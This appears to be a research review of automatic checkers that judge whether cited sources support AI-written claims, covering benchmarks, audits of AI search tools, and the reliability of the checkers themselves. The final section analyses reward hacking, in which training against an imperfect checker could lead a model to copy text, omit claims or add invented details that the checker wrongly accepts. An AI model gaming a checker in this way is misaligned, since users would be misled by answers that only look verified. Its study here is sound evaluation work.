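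A clause with "even though" caused the opposite error. In the example, Jesse helped Skylar study even though she had homework to do. DeBERTa gave a high contradiction score to the statement that Jesse had homework, perhaps because it treated the contrast as a denial.

How often this happens is unclear. DeBERTa accepted between 0% and 86% of the statements that people had marked wrong, depending on the dataset and on which model wrote the statements. However, few statements were marked wrong, and some of those were badly formed sentences. In preliminary tests, various language models were only about 65% accurate at deciding whether a text asserted an embedded statement, such as what someone heard or said. The main experiments used GPT-4o mini and Mistral Large 2, so they don't show how the strongest judges of late 2026 handle the same sentences.

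### Tests built from small edits

SummEdits, a benchmark from *LLMs as Factual Reasoners* (2023), contains summaries in ten domains with small edits, some of which introduce an error. The best model in 2023, GPT-4, scored eight percent below estimated human performance. *SummExecEdit* (2024) is a harder successor that also requires the checker to explain the error. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the best detection accuracy, at 73%. The best joint score for detection and explanation was 0.49, from Claude 3 Opus, so a checker may correctly flag a summary but misidentify the error. These models are now well behind the frontier.

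Small edits make it easy to see which change a checker missed, but a high detection rate can be misleading. Many unaltered claims in the Deep-Research Citation Benchmark also lacked support, so a checker may have rejected some altered claims for that reason rather than because of the edit. A fairer score would count a detection only when the checker accepts the original claim and rejects the edited one.

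A judge may also reject an altered claim because it has memorized the true fact. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) avoids this by editing the passages instead of the answer. A true answer then loses its support, and a judge that relies on memory will still accept it. The method suits citation checking, but only 15 of the 300 examples change a negation or a word such as "may", and 46 change a cause.

The edits can be faulty. Verma first asked a language model to alter legal claims, but the model often changed text that belonged to other citations, so the final test changed only the citations.

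The larger uncertainty is whether planted errors resemble the ones that models make unprompted. *HALLMARK* (2026) compared the two in the related task of checking whether bibliography entries are accurate. Real entries with small alterations were the hardest to catch, whether the errors were planted or authentic. In the authentic set, no checker working without outside tools caught more than a quarter of the entries with swapped authors, but the set had only 12 such entries.

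The closest evidence on wording errors comes from the paper-rewriting study, in which two checkers from different providers agreed on 86.6% of 1,323 edits. One of the researchers then judged 30 edits that the first checker had accepted and the second had rejected. Thirteen had changed the paper's claims, which the first checker had missed. One was uncertain, and the other 16 were false alarms by the second checker. The researcher did not review edits that both checkers had accepted, so the overall miss rate is unknown.

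## Tests on scientific and medical claims

Scientific and medical texts are full of hedges, numbers and negations, and checking them also takes specialist knowledge. A passage about *Drosophila* can support a claim about fruit flies, but only if the checker connects the two names. Small differences in patients, dose or equipment can determine whether a source applies. Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* (2024) describes a chatbot that recommended a starting dose of 360 joules for a monophasic defibrillator, which sends current in one direction. The chatbot's source covered only biphasic defibrillators, which send a smaller current in both directions.

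Many results appear only in tables and figures. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4o to convert the tables and figures in the clinical guidelines into text before the chatbots read them. A chatbot could therefore have quoted a transcription error and still passed the check for exact wording.

### SciFact

Wadden, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fact or Fiction*, built SciFact, a widely used set of 1,409 biomedical claims. They started from sentences in published papers that cite other papers. Annotators rewrote each sentence as up to three short claims without seeing the cited paper's abstract, so they couldn't borrow its wording. Other annotators then compared each claim with the abstract and chose a label:

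- *Supports* (556 claims)
- *Refutes* (337)
- *NoInfo*, if the abstract doesn't settle the claim (516)

For the first two labels, annotators also marked the smallest set of sentences that justified the label. Two annotators independently labelled the same 232 pairs, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.75.

Authors rarely cite papers that contradict them, so an expert created refuted examples by writing negated versions of some claims, avoiding obvious words such as "not". This seems to have kept the wording from revealing the label, since a model given only the claims was right 44.5% of the time, not much better than always choosing the most common label.

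Wadden and colleagues then examined the mistakes of their own checker. These examples show what it would have needed to work out:

| Claim | Evidence in the abstract | Missing step | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapamycin slows ageing in fruit flies. | Adult *Drosophila* lived longer when fed rapamycin. | *Drosophila* is a fruit fly. | Supports |
| Weight-loss surgery helps to resolve diabetes. | The hazard ratio was 9.29 (95% interval 6.84 to 12.62). | A ratio reliably above 1 means improvement here. | Supports |
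| The protein MVP makes tumours less aggressive. | Removing MVP inhibited tumour progression. | MVP must therefore promote it. | Refutes |
| Diets low in saturated fat harm infants' development. | The intervention group developed at least as well as the control group. | The intervention was a diet low in saturated fat. | Refutes |

Their checker also confused increases with decreases. In the published example of this error, the claim is about glucose-6-phosphate dehydrogenase, but the evidence is about 6PGD, which usually stands for 6-phosphogluconate dehydrogenase, a different enzyme. The example is labeled "refutes", although NoInfo looks more accurate, which suggests that people struggle with the vocabulary too.

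### Abstracts and full papers

SciFact uses abstracts because they are quicker to label than full papers and because earlier attempts to label full papers had produced low agreement between experts. In one set of 314 citations to 20 papers, agreement was only 21.7%.

An abstract leaves out most of the paper. Annotators found evidence for or against the claim in 63% of the cited abstracts. A perfect checker given only abstracts would therefore have flagged more than a third of these citations for lack of evidence, even though the rest of the paper may well have supported the claim in many cases.

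*Evaluating Language Models for Biomedical Fact-Checking* (2025) uses full papers instead to check claims about how particular mutations affect cancer and its treatment. A program splits each paper into passages, ranks them by relevance and gives the checker the top few, so selecting evidence is again a problem.

### CliniFact

Zhang, Bornet and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset for evaluating clinical research claims in large language models*, generated 1,970 claims from a US registry of clinical trials. Every claim follows a template, for example that one treatment is superior to another on a stated outcome. A program paired each claim with an abstract and assigned one of three labels:

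| Label | Abstract | Result of the trial | Claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Reports the trial's results | Statistically significant (p below 0.05) | 562 |
| Inconclusive | Reports the trial's results | Not significant | 383 |
| Not enough information | Gives only background to the trial | Either | 1,025 |

The "inconclusive" label tests whether a checker can judge statistical strength. For example, one claim is that a nerve block relieves pain better than an injection around the joint on the day after surgery. The abstract covers the same treatments and outcome, but it doesn't support the claim because the average pain scores were 2.9 and 3.0, with a p-value of 0.76.

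Reviewers corrected the program's labels in the test split, which holds a fifth of the claims. The original labels had matched theirs only 80% of the time, so a fair number of the uncorrected labels in the other splits are probably wrong.

### An entailment model and three language models

*An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (Lakshmi Narayanan, Narenkarthik and Naren Kumar, 2026) compared four checkers on 448 SciFact claims and 1,587 CliniFact claims. One was DeBERTa, an entailment model trained on general inference and fact-checking data. The other three were small open language models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Mistral 7B). For each claim, a program picked the five most relevant sentences from the source. The language models received all five together, while DeBERTa scored each one separately.

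| Checker | Accuracy on SciFact | Accuracy on CliniFact |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.74 | 0.27 |
| The three language models | 0.70 to 0.78 | 0.79 to 0.84 |

DeBERTa's score on CliniFact seems to suggest that entailment models can't handle clinical text. But at least half of its errors there came from the rule that turned its five sets of scores into one verdict:

1. Weight each sentence's entailment and contradiction probabilities by the sentence's relevance, and add up each kind over the five sentences.
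2. Divide the entailment total by the sum of the two totals. The result is the support share, and the remainder is the contradiction share.
3. Answer "Support" if the support share is at least 0.52, "Contradict" if the contradiction share is at least 0.52, and "Not Enough Evidence" otherwise.

The rule leaves out the neutral probabilities so that four irrelevant sentences can't outweigh one that clearly supports the claim. But when all five sentences are irrelevant, the verdict depends on the small entailment and contradiction probabilities that remain. For one claim with too little evidence, 97% of the weighted probability was neutral. The other 3% split into roughly 1.65% entailment and 1.35% contradiction, which gave a support share of 0.55 and the verdict "Support". All three language models labelled this claim correctly.

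Because the two shares add up to 1, the rule could return "Not Enough Evidence" only when the support share was between 0.48 and 0.52. DeBERTa returned this label for just 47 of the 1,025 claims that should have received it. It labelled 447 as supported and 531 as contradicted.

The researchers had chosen the rule and its threshold using 166 SciFact claims that were all either supported or contradicted. "Not Enough Evidence" was always wrong on those claims, so the test favoured a rule that almost never gave that answer. The SciFact claims in the final comparison were also all either supported or contradicted, so the problem showed up only on CliniFact.

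Of the 978 errors on claims with too little evidence, about 600 (61.5%) had more than 90% of the weighted probability on neutral. DeBERTa had scored these sentences correctly, but the rule discarded the result. In the other 380 or so, DeBERTa's neutral scores were lower, so the model probably caused some of those errors.

DeBERTa also labelled 166 supported CliniFact claims as contradicted. Counting the neutral scores would at best have changed these labels to "Not Enough Evidence", which is also wrong. The likely causes of these errors are the model itself and the use of single sentences as input.

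Zhang, Bornet and colleagues took BioBERT, a small model pretrained on biomedical text, and trained it further on CliniFact. It reached 80.2% accuracy and identified 81% of the claims with too little information, while Llama 3 70B reached only 53.6% accuracy after similar training. Their tests included the inconclusive claims. Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues left these out, so their results don't show whether the newer language models can recognise a trial that found no significant difference.

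The language models made different kinds of error. These rates cover both datasets, with some calculated from the published counts:

| Checker | Unsupported claims accepted | Supported claims rejected |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 39% | 32% |
| Mistral 7B | 20% | 18% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8% | 26% |
| Qwen3 8B | 3% | 37% |

Llama and Qwen3 had almost the same overall accuracy (81%), but Qwen3 accepted far fewer unsupported claims.

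The researchers tried to reduce errors by accepting "Support" or "Contradict" only when DeBERTa and a language model agreed, and answering "Not Enough Evidence" otherwise. For Qwen3, this corrected 11 wrong verdicts but overturned 133 correct ones. Like the cautious rules that Pavlíček and colleagues tested, it mostly turned correct verdicts into refusals to decide. DeBERTa's faulty rule made it a poor second checker, so combining two checkers that both work well might still reduce errors.

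### SourceCheckup

SourceCheckup, which its developers described in February 2024, automatically checks the sources that chatbots give for medical answers. It works in four steps:

1. A language model writes medical questions based on Mayo Clinic pages for patients, UpToDate articles for doctors, and posts on a Reddit forum.
2. A chatbot answers each question and lists its sources.
3. The program splits the answer into separate statements.
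4. GPT-4 judges whether the sources support each statement.

The developers used it to test five chatbots on 1,200 questions, which produced over 40,000 pairs of statements and sources. GPT-4 with web search did best, but up to 30% of its statements had no support from any source it gave, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one such statement. For questions based on Reddit, only 30% of its answers were fully supported. For Gemini Pro, as few as 10% of answers were fully supported. These figures describe the chatbots of early 2024, which are now old.

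A statement passed if any source in the answer supported it, even if that source was not the one cited for it. This is more lenient than checking each citation. But four of the five chatbots often gave web addresses that didn't work, so their scores reflect missing pages as well as unsupportive ones. *When fluency outpaces provenance* (2026) recommends checking separately whether a source exists, whether it supports the statement, and whether it is adequate for the user's situation.

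Physicians reviewed hundreds of statements and their sources to validate the judge, GPT-4. It agreed with the physicians' consensus more often than the physicians agreed with each other. This comparison favours GPT-4, because a consensus removes some of the individual physicians' mistakes, though Stanford HAI calls the model's reliability surprising. Suppose every physician is right 85% of the time and their errors are independent. Two of them will agree on about 75% of yes-or-no judgments, but each will agree with the majority verdict of three other physicians on about 81%. A model as accurate as one physician would therefore agree with the consensus more often than two physicians agree with each other. A fairer test would compare GPT-4 and a physician against the same consensus, formed without either of them.

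### Exact quotes from clinical guidelines

A chatbot's claims are easier to check when it quotes its source exactly, because a program can confirm that the quoted words appear in the source. Zhang and colleagues tested how much this helps, using guidelines on heart disease and diabetes. Fourteen models answered 222 questions that GPT-4o-mini had written from the guidelines. Each model received relevant sections and had to attach a short, exact quote to every clinical claim.

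Eleven of the models attached a real quote to more than 90% of their claims. But according to the judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the quotes fully supported only 33.8 to 79.0% of the claims that had one, depending on the model. The last column below shows the share of all claims that had full support once the judge had also searched the sections the model had read:

| Model | Claims with a real quote | Of those, fully supported by the quote | All claims, after the search |
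|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 99.1% | 79.0% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 76.9% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 44.1% | 38.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.8% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.8% | 88.4% |

A program that looked only for real quotes would have passed 98% of Claude Opus 5's claims, even though most of those quotes left part of the claim unsupported. The judge sorted the 3,145 shortfalls across all fourteen models into four types:

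| Type | What the claim does | Shortfalls |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported addition | Adds something the quote doesn't mention | 2,725 (87%) |
| Strength inflation | Turns "may consider" into "should", or drops a hedge | 293 (9%) |
| Scope inflation | Extends a statement about one group of patients to others | 115 (4%) |
| Causal upgrade | Presents an association as a cause | 12 (0.4%) |

In one unsupported addition, GLM-5.2 wrote that doctors prefer high-intensity statins for patients at high risk of heart disease, gave the doses of two drugs, and said they can lower LDL cholesterol by at least 50%. The quote named the drugs and mentioned "high-intensity" reductions, but gave no doses or percentage. A cardiologist would probably know that "high-intensity" means a reduction of at least 50%, so for that reader only the doses lack support, but most patients would need a source for the percentage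 too.

According to the judge, the missing evidence was usually in text that the models had already read, so the low scores don't mean that the models invented most of these details.

The instructions to give a short quote were also partly responsible. When the researchers asked for a quote that supported every point of the claim, the share of all Claude Opus 5's claims that were fully supported by their quotes rose from 37% to 54%. Long sentences also made the task harder. Over half of Claude Opus 5's claims with quotes had at least 35 words, compared with 29% of GPT-5.4's. But GPT-5.4 also did better on claims of similar length, so length explains only part of the gap.

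The judge may also have been slightly too strict. In the 70-claim check described earlier, both researchers accepted every full rating, but one would have raised 4 of the 30 partial ratings to full support and the other 5. If the same proportion of all partial ratings were raised, the average share of quoted claims with full support would be about 62% instead of 55%. The sample is too small to correct the scores of individual models.

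### Citation errors in published papers

Human authors also make citation errors, as they did with the 1980 letter about opioid addiction, so an AI system's error rate is more informative when compared with a human one. Sarol, Ming and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing citation integrity in biomedical publications*, studied *quotation errors*, in which a paper misreports a source it cites. They manually annotated 100 highly cited biomedical papers and citations to them, and developed programs to detect the errors. They note that people find such errors hard to spot.

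SciFact's annotators found no evidence in 37% of the cited abstracts, but this isn't the error rate of human citations, because it includes papers with the evidence outside the abstract. It also isn't comparable with SourceCheckup's 30%, because SourceCheckup used web pages, a different judge and a different rule for what counts as support. A fair baseline would apply the same checker and standard to human-written papers and AI-generated reports, using the full text of the sources for both.

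*Fabricated citations*, a recent audit of 2.5 million biomedical papers, covers the separate problem of references that don't exist. It found 4,046 among 97.1 million references. The share of papers with at least one rose from about one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025. The true number may be higher, because the researchers measured how often the detection program was right when it flagged a reference, but not how many invented references it missed. A real paper that doesn't support the sentence citing it would pass this audit.

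### Support and correct conclusions

A checker's verdict on a medical citation doesn't show whether the medical conclusion is right. In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) used PubMedQA, a set of questions about published studies, to compare the verdicts of a three-billion-parameter AttrScore model with whether each study's conclusion was "yes" or "no". Over 843 examples, agreement was almost exactly what chance would produce (kappa = 0.02).

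Goo and colleagues had expected this, because AttrScore judges whether evidence supports a claim, not whether the conclusion is positive or negative. If a study finds that a drug doesn't help, the answer to whether it helps is "no", but the study fully supports the claim that the drug doesn't help.

The result is harder to interpret if the claims were made by rewriting the questions as positive statements, such as "the drug helps". A good checker should then accept the claims whose questions were answered "yes" and reject the others, so a kappa near zero would mean that AttrScore misread the studies. It did much better on SciFact, where it passed 90% of the supported claims, though four stricter checkers passed only 25 to 50%.

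An example from the SciFact study shows how support differs from truth. Wadden and colleagues ran their system on COVID-19 research, using the claim that patients had responded well to the drug combination lopinavir/ritonavir. One abstract reported that the amount of virus fell significantly after treatment, while another reported that the drugs had failed to cure patients. A chatbot could accurately cite the first abstract for the claim and the second against it, and a good checker should pass both citations. Wadden and colleagues labelled each abstract separately because deciding whether a scientific claim is true overall would take a systematic review by a team of experts.

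## Audits of AI search and research tools that rely on automatic checkers

An audit asks a product many questions and counts how often its citations support its claims. An influential 2023 audit used human labels, but most later ones have used an automatic checker, so their failure rates reflect the checker's mistakes as well as the product's.

### The 2023 audit of AI search engines

In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) tested Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat. Each engine received 1,450 questions, including old Google searches, new Reddit posts and essay questions from an Oxford college's entrance exam. Thirty-four annotators judged the answers using the AIS definition of support.

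As in ALCE, *citation recall* is the share of sentences that their citations fully support, and *citation precision* is the share of citations that support their sentence. A citation that supports only part of a sentence counts as supporting it if the sentence's citations together support all of it and no single one does. Suppose an answer has three sentences. The first cites two pages that each support a different half of it, the second cites a page that doesn't support it, and the third cites nothing. Recall is 1/3 and precision is 2/3.

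On average, 51.5% of sentences were fully supported by their citations (recall), and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to (precision). Recall was lower partly because it counts a sentence without a citation as a failure. An audit that ignored uncited sentences would have reported higher recall for the same answers.

The engines whose answers seemed most useful had the least precise citations (a correlation of −0.96, though across only four engines). Liu and colleagues suggest that some engines copied or closely paraphrased web pages, which makes their sentences easy to support with a citation but often less relevant to the question.

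### Longer searches and factual support

Besides comparing 14 models, Onweller and colleagues varied how many tool calls, such as web searches, two of them could make before writing a report. These are the shares of citations that passed the language-model judge's factual check:

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
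| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

The paper's headline figure, a fall of about 42%, averages drops of 62 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 22 for Claude Opus 4.6. The shares of working links and relevant pages stayed above 92% throughout. Onweller and colleagues conclude that the models still find suitable pages after a long search but get worse at reporting what the pages say.

The scoring rules may also have contributed to the decline. If a citation comes at the end of a passage, the program applies it to all the uncited sentences before it. It then tests each claim against one page at a time and counts the claim as unsupported if the judge is uncertain. A model that has read more pages may combine several of them in one sentence or put one citation after a longer passage. Either would lower the score, even if the cited pages together supported every claim. The researchers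 reviewed 50 to 100 verdicts by hand to calibrate the judge but gave no agreement rate, so it is hard to tell how much of the decline comes from the models.

### Supported claims from unsuitable sources

Some bad citations pass any check of support. For *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) collected answers from ten search models to 11,200 Stack Exchange questions and scored 761,495 citations on three criteria:

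- *Fidelity*: whether the sentence accurately reflects the page. 30.6% of citations failed.
- *Suitability*: whether this type of source is credible enough for the subject. 27.1% failed.
- *Purpose*: whether the page's aim fits the question. A promotional page cited for a factual question would fail, as 5.1% of citations did.

About 22% of all citations passed on fidelity but failed exactly one of the other criteria. These were nearly a third of the citations that a support check alone would have approved. The models ranked differently on the two main criteria, fidelity and suitability. GPT-5 failed on fidelity in 42.3% of cases and on suitability in 8.0%, while Claude Haiku failed on fidelity in 12.3% and on suitability in 30.1%.

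All ten models reached the same conclusion on a question about vitamin A in fish oil, but Anthropic's models cited the US National Institutes of Health, while Perplexity's and Google's cited marketing blogs.

The suitability score depends only on the subject and the type of publication, so a careful blog by a specialist would get the same score as a poor one on the same subject. Experts largely agreed on the scores for each combination, but the failure rate measures how often models chose a risky kind of source rather than how often the page itself was unreliable.

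The judge was GPT-4o-mini. On samples of 200 for each labelling task, its kappa with the majority label of three annotators ranged from 0.79 to 0.88. The paper also found that between 71% and 96% of answers, depending on the model, had at least one failing citation, and even small checking errors matter for this result. If a checker wrongly flagged 5% of good citations, independently of one another, it would flag at least one citation in 37% of answers whose nine citations were all good (1 − 0.95⁹).

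### Tracing an error to one agent

Research systems often divide the work among several agents. Searchers find and summarise pages, researchers write notes from the summaries, and an orchestrator writes the final report. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, look for the agent that introduced each error by comparing what each agent wrote with the text it received.

Suppose a researcher's notes say that a bridge opened in 1932, citing page A, that it is 1,100 metres long, citing page B, and that it cost £6 million, with no citation. The orchestrator can go wrong in four ways:

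| Error | Orchestrator's sentence | Citation |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | The bridge opened in 1930. | Page A |
| Reliance on uncited input | The bridge cost £6 million. | Page A |
| Uncited output | The bridge opened in 1932. | None |
| Insufficient citations | The bridge opened in 1932 and is 1,100 metres long. | Page A |

If the orchestrator represented its notes correctly, the program next tests the agent that wrote them. It continues backwards in this way until it finds an error or reaches a web page.

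The researchers applied this method to three open systems on 20 questions. They attributed 84.7% of the errors in the final reports from Nvidia's AI-Q to its orchestrator. About 30% of the orchestrator's errors were hallucinations, and the rest were citation mistakes. Yet in a separate sample of sentences from each agent, only 31% of the orchestrator's sentences contained mistakes, compared with 71% of the researcher agents' sentences.

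This contrast has two likely causes. Many of the researcher agents' sentences never reach the report. The program also checks the orchestrator first and stops at the first error, so if a researcher agent and the orchestrator both mishandle a claim, the program attributes the error only to the orchestrator. A developer who fixed the orchestrator might then find more errors from the earlier agents.

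The checker, GPT-5-mini, assigned the same label as people for 76% of 50 sentences (kappa 0.62, compared with 0.71 between two annotators). That is reasonable agreement for a task with six labels, but about a quarter of the checker's labels would need correcting. Hirsch and colleagues also instructed AI-Q's orchestrator not to use uncited information, and citation recall rose from 64.5% to 69.6%. The standard errors were 3.9 and 3.2 points, so the improvement could be due to chance.

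### Two audits of Google's AI Overviews

AI Overviews are the AI-written summaries that Google shows above its search results. Two audits from 2026 reported very different rates of unsupported claims in them. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) found that the cited pages did not support 11.0% of 98,020 claims. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) tested only health questions, and its checker rejected 52.9% of 12,175 cited statements. The focus on health doesn't explain the gap, because only 5.2% of the health claims in the first audit lacked support.

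| | Xu and colleagues | Agnoli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Data collected | March and April 2026 | September 2026 |
| Questions | Trending Google searches | Questions written to test medical chatbots |
| What counts as one claim | A single fact | A paragraph or bullet point |
| Evidence | Every readable page cited in the overview | Only the pages cited for that statement |
| Checker | Grok 4.1 Fast, a general language model | HallOumi, a specialised checker with 8 billion parameters |
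| Agreement with human labels | 98 of 100 verdicts | 81 of 100 verdicts |

HallOumi was too strict. In 16 of its 19 disagreements with the human labels, it rejected a statement that a person had accepted. To correct for this, Agnoli and colleagues used its pass rates on the human-labelled statements, which were 76.1% for those that people accepted and 9.1% for those they rejected. If *p* is the true share of supported statements, HallOumi should pass 0.761*p* + 0.091(1 − *p*) of all statements. It passed 47.1%, which gives *p* = 56.7%.

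After the correction, 43% of the statements still lack support, so HallOumi's strictness explains only part of the gap between the audits. The correction is imprecise, with a 95% interval for *p* from 45% to 69%, and it relies on 100 statements, each labelled by one person.

The choice of evidence probably explains some of the remaining difference. A claim with the wrong page attached would pass in the first audit if another page in the overview supported it, but fail in the second. The type of question may matter too, though its length seems to matter little, since HallOumi's pass rate rose only to 49.9% for short, single questions. Oumi, the company behind HallOumi, had earlier found support for 67% of statements in AI Overviews using the same checker, so even a shared checker doesn't make two audits comparable.

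The 11.0% figure could be too high or too low. Xu and colleagues didn't read cited pages on social media and video sites. If those pages had supported every flagged claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would have fallen to about 5.3%. Only 48% of claims in the climate category passed, mainly because weather forecasts had changed by the time the program read the pages. But Grok was too lenient in both of its errors in the human check. Accepted claims made up 89% of the total, so if 5% of them lacked support, the overall rate would rise by more than four percentage points.

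Agnoli and colleagues also used GPT-4.1 to grade the overviews against criteria written by physicians. The grades for accuracy and completeness were unrelated to the share of supported statements (a correlation of 0.01), so the citation audit was a poor guide to which overviews gave good medical answers.

### The same outputs with different checkers

Differences between audits could always come from the product or the questions. Giving the same outputs to several checkers removes both explanations.

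*Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* did this for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which cited YouTube videos for its answers. Three language models judged 11,943 pairs of claims and videos, using each video's transcript, title, description and upload date:

| Judge | Claims unsupported, by subject | Agreement with first annotator | Agreement with second annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.8–6.0% | 90.2% | 95.0% |
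| Grok 4.1 Fast | 3.7–6.5% | 80.4% | 90.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 12.2–18.7% | 82.4% | 94.1% |

Most of the gap between GPT-5.2's flag rate and those of Gemini and Grok comes from overstated claims. GPT-5.2 flagged 18.7% of the general-knowledge claims, and 60% of those flags were for overstatement. Excluding overstatement flags, the rates were 7.4% for GPT-5.2, 5.6% for Gemini and 5.8% for Grok.

The human labels don't show which standard is right. GPT-5.2 agreed with the first annotator less often than Gemini did, but it agreed with the second, who labelled different claims, almost as often as Gemini did. Gemini had judged half the claims in each sample supported and half unsupported, although it had flagged only about 5% of the full set as unsupported. The samples therefore don't give a reliable estimate of how often GPT-5.2 rejects an ordinary supported claim.

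None of the three judges had access to the visuals in the videos. When Gemini 3 Flash was given the videos for a balanced sample of about 1,000 pairs, the share it accepted rose from 50% to 63%, so about a quarter of the flags in that sample had apparently depended on missing evidence.

Goo and colleagues, who also propose a statistical guarantee for such checkers, found an even wider range of unsupported rates for scientific answers. They had five checkers judge citations from four open language models, used alone and in two research pipelines, OpenScholar and PaperQA2. The unsupported rate ran from about 3% with the most lenient checker, AttrScore, to about 18% with the strictest, a DeBERTa entailment model. For the same outputs, the choice of checker changed the rate by a factor of three to six. Showing a checker only the beginning of each passage also inflated the rate severalfold.

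The researchers then compared three of the checkers on 300 citations. They measured agreement separately for passes and flags. For flags, this is twice the number of citations that both checkers flagged, divided by the total number of flags from the two. The published percentages make it possible to work out the counts:

| Checkers | Flags from each | Flagged by both | Agreement on flags | Highest possible | Agreement on passes |
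|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttrScore and DeBERTa | 13 and 53 | 9 | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.91 |
| AttrScore and GPT-4o | 13 and 20 | 5 | 0.30 | 0.79 | 0.96 |
| DeBERTa and GPT-4o | 53 and 20 | 11 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.90 |

Goo and colleagues conclude that the checkers agree on which citations have support but not on which to flag. The first finding is weaker than it looks because the checkers passed most citations, so their agreement on passes would have been 0.87 to 0.94 even if each checker's flags had been assigned at random. Their agreement on flags was low but well above the 0.05 to 0.10 expected by chance.

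The disagreements also have different causes. AttrScore and DeBERTa could not have had an agreement score above 0.39 on flags, because DeBERTa flagged four times as many citations. DeBERTa flagged 9 of the 13 citations that AttrScore flagged, so the two differed mainly in strictness. AttrScore and GPT-4o were about equally strict but shared only five flags, which suggests that they detect different problems. Their agreement estimate is rough because there were so few flags, and its 95% interval runs from 0.08 to 0.50. An overseer who read only the citations flagged by one of these two checkers would miss most of those flagged by the other.

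Nobody labelled these 300 citations by hand, so the true support rate is unknown. DeBERTa's error rates on a benchmark can't be used to estimate it. On SciFact, DeBERTa passed only 25% of the supported claims and flagged 97% of the unsupported ones, but it passed 82% of these citations. Putting those numbers into the correction that Agnoli and colleagues used gives a support rate of about 360%, which is impossible. DeBERTa must make far fewer false rejections on these answers than on SciFact, so a correction needs human labels from the answers being audited.

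A comparison can hold across checkers even when the unsupported rates vary. With all five checkers, the research pipelines had unsupported rates a few points higher than the same models working alone. In the video audit, however, Gemini and Grok found the fewest unsupported claims in medicine, while GPT-5.2 found the fewest in economics. A comparison or trend from one fixed checker is therefore reasonable evidence if the checker makes similar errors on everything it compares. Confirming this requires a hand-labelled sample from each system or condition.

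Rates from different papers can be compared only if the papers have much in common, including the questions, the size of a claim, the evidence and the checker. AI search may well have improved since 2023, but comparing the 51.5% of sentences with full support in that year's audit with the 89% of supported claims in the first audit of AI Overviews doesn't measure the improvement.

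## Training experiments that reward a checker's approval

Developers also use checkers to train models. In a common form of reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to the same question, a checker scores them, and training makes the above-average answers more likely. If an answer scored well only because the checker wrongly accepted a citation, training reinforces whatever in the answer led to the mistake.

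Training a model to win a checker's approval makes the checker's benchmark score less informative. A benchmark estimates how often the checker errs on one mix of sentences, and training changes that mix. A checker that wrongly passes one kind of sentence will look accurate if the model rarely writes it, but after training the model may write it constantly. In the test by Gao and colleagues, even picking the answer with the highest automatic score out of four inflated the scores, and training repeats this kind of selection thousands of times.

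### How false rejections can change what a model writes

Suppose a model gains one point for each sentence the checker passes and loses one for each sentence it flags. If a sentence passes with probability *p*, its expected reward is *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1. The checker in this invented example is too strict, especially with sentences that draw on two sources:

| Way of writing a sentence | Truly supported | Checker passes | Expected reward |
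|---|---|---|---|
| Copy a sentence from the source | 100% | 98% | +0.96 |
| Paraphrase one source | 95% | 60% | +0.20 |
| Combine two sources | 90% | 40% | −0.20 |
| Leave the sentence out | – | – | 0 |

Copying earns more reward than paraphrasing, and omitting a sentence earns more than writing one that combines sources. Suppose the model starts with 10 copied sentences, 50 paraphrases and 40 sentences that combine sources. The checker passes 55.8% of them, although 93.5% are supported. After training, the model copies instead of paraphrasing and omits the 40 sentences that combined sources. The checker's pass rate rises by 42 points to 98%, but true support rises by only 6.5 points, and the answers contain 40% fewer sentences.

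Real judges can be this strict. Some that Leung and colleagues tested rejected nearly half of the supported citations. The researchers warn that training with such a judge could make models hedge too much or cite too little, but they did not train a model to test this.

False acceptances can do more direct harm. If the checker also passed 70% of sentences that added an invented detail to the source's wording, each such sentence would receive an expected 0.40 points, twice as much as a faithful paraphrase.

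### GopherCite

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a 280-billion-parameter DeepMind model that answered questions from Google search results and backed each answer with an exact quote. To train it, the researchers showed people two answers to the same question. The raters marked whether each answer was a reasonable reply, which the paper calls "plausible", and whether the quote supported all of it. They then chose the answer they preferred, and could also consider how helpful, fluent and short each one was.

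The researchers trained a *reward model*, which predicts how much people will like an answer, on about 27,400 of these comparisons and another 5,817 that they generated automatically from a fact-checking dataset. As a secondary task, the model learned to predict whether an answer was both supported and plausible. The reward therefore reflected more than whether the quote supported the answer. Like the raters, the model received only the quote and not the rest of the page, so it couldn't detect a quote taken out of context.

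There were two ways to use the reward model. One was reinforcement learning, and the other was to generate many answers and keep the one with the highest score. People then rated the results. The table gives the share of answers they considered both supported and plausible:

| Method | 115 short factual questions | 121 questions asking for explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on good examples, first answer | 50.4% | 36.4% |
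| Reinforcement learning, first answer | 60.9% | 46.3% |
| Fine-tuned, best-scoring of 64 answers | 80.0% | 57.9% |
| Reinforcement learning, best-scoring answer | 74.8% (of 64) | 66.9% (of 16) |

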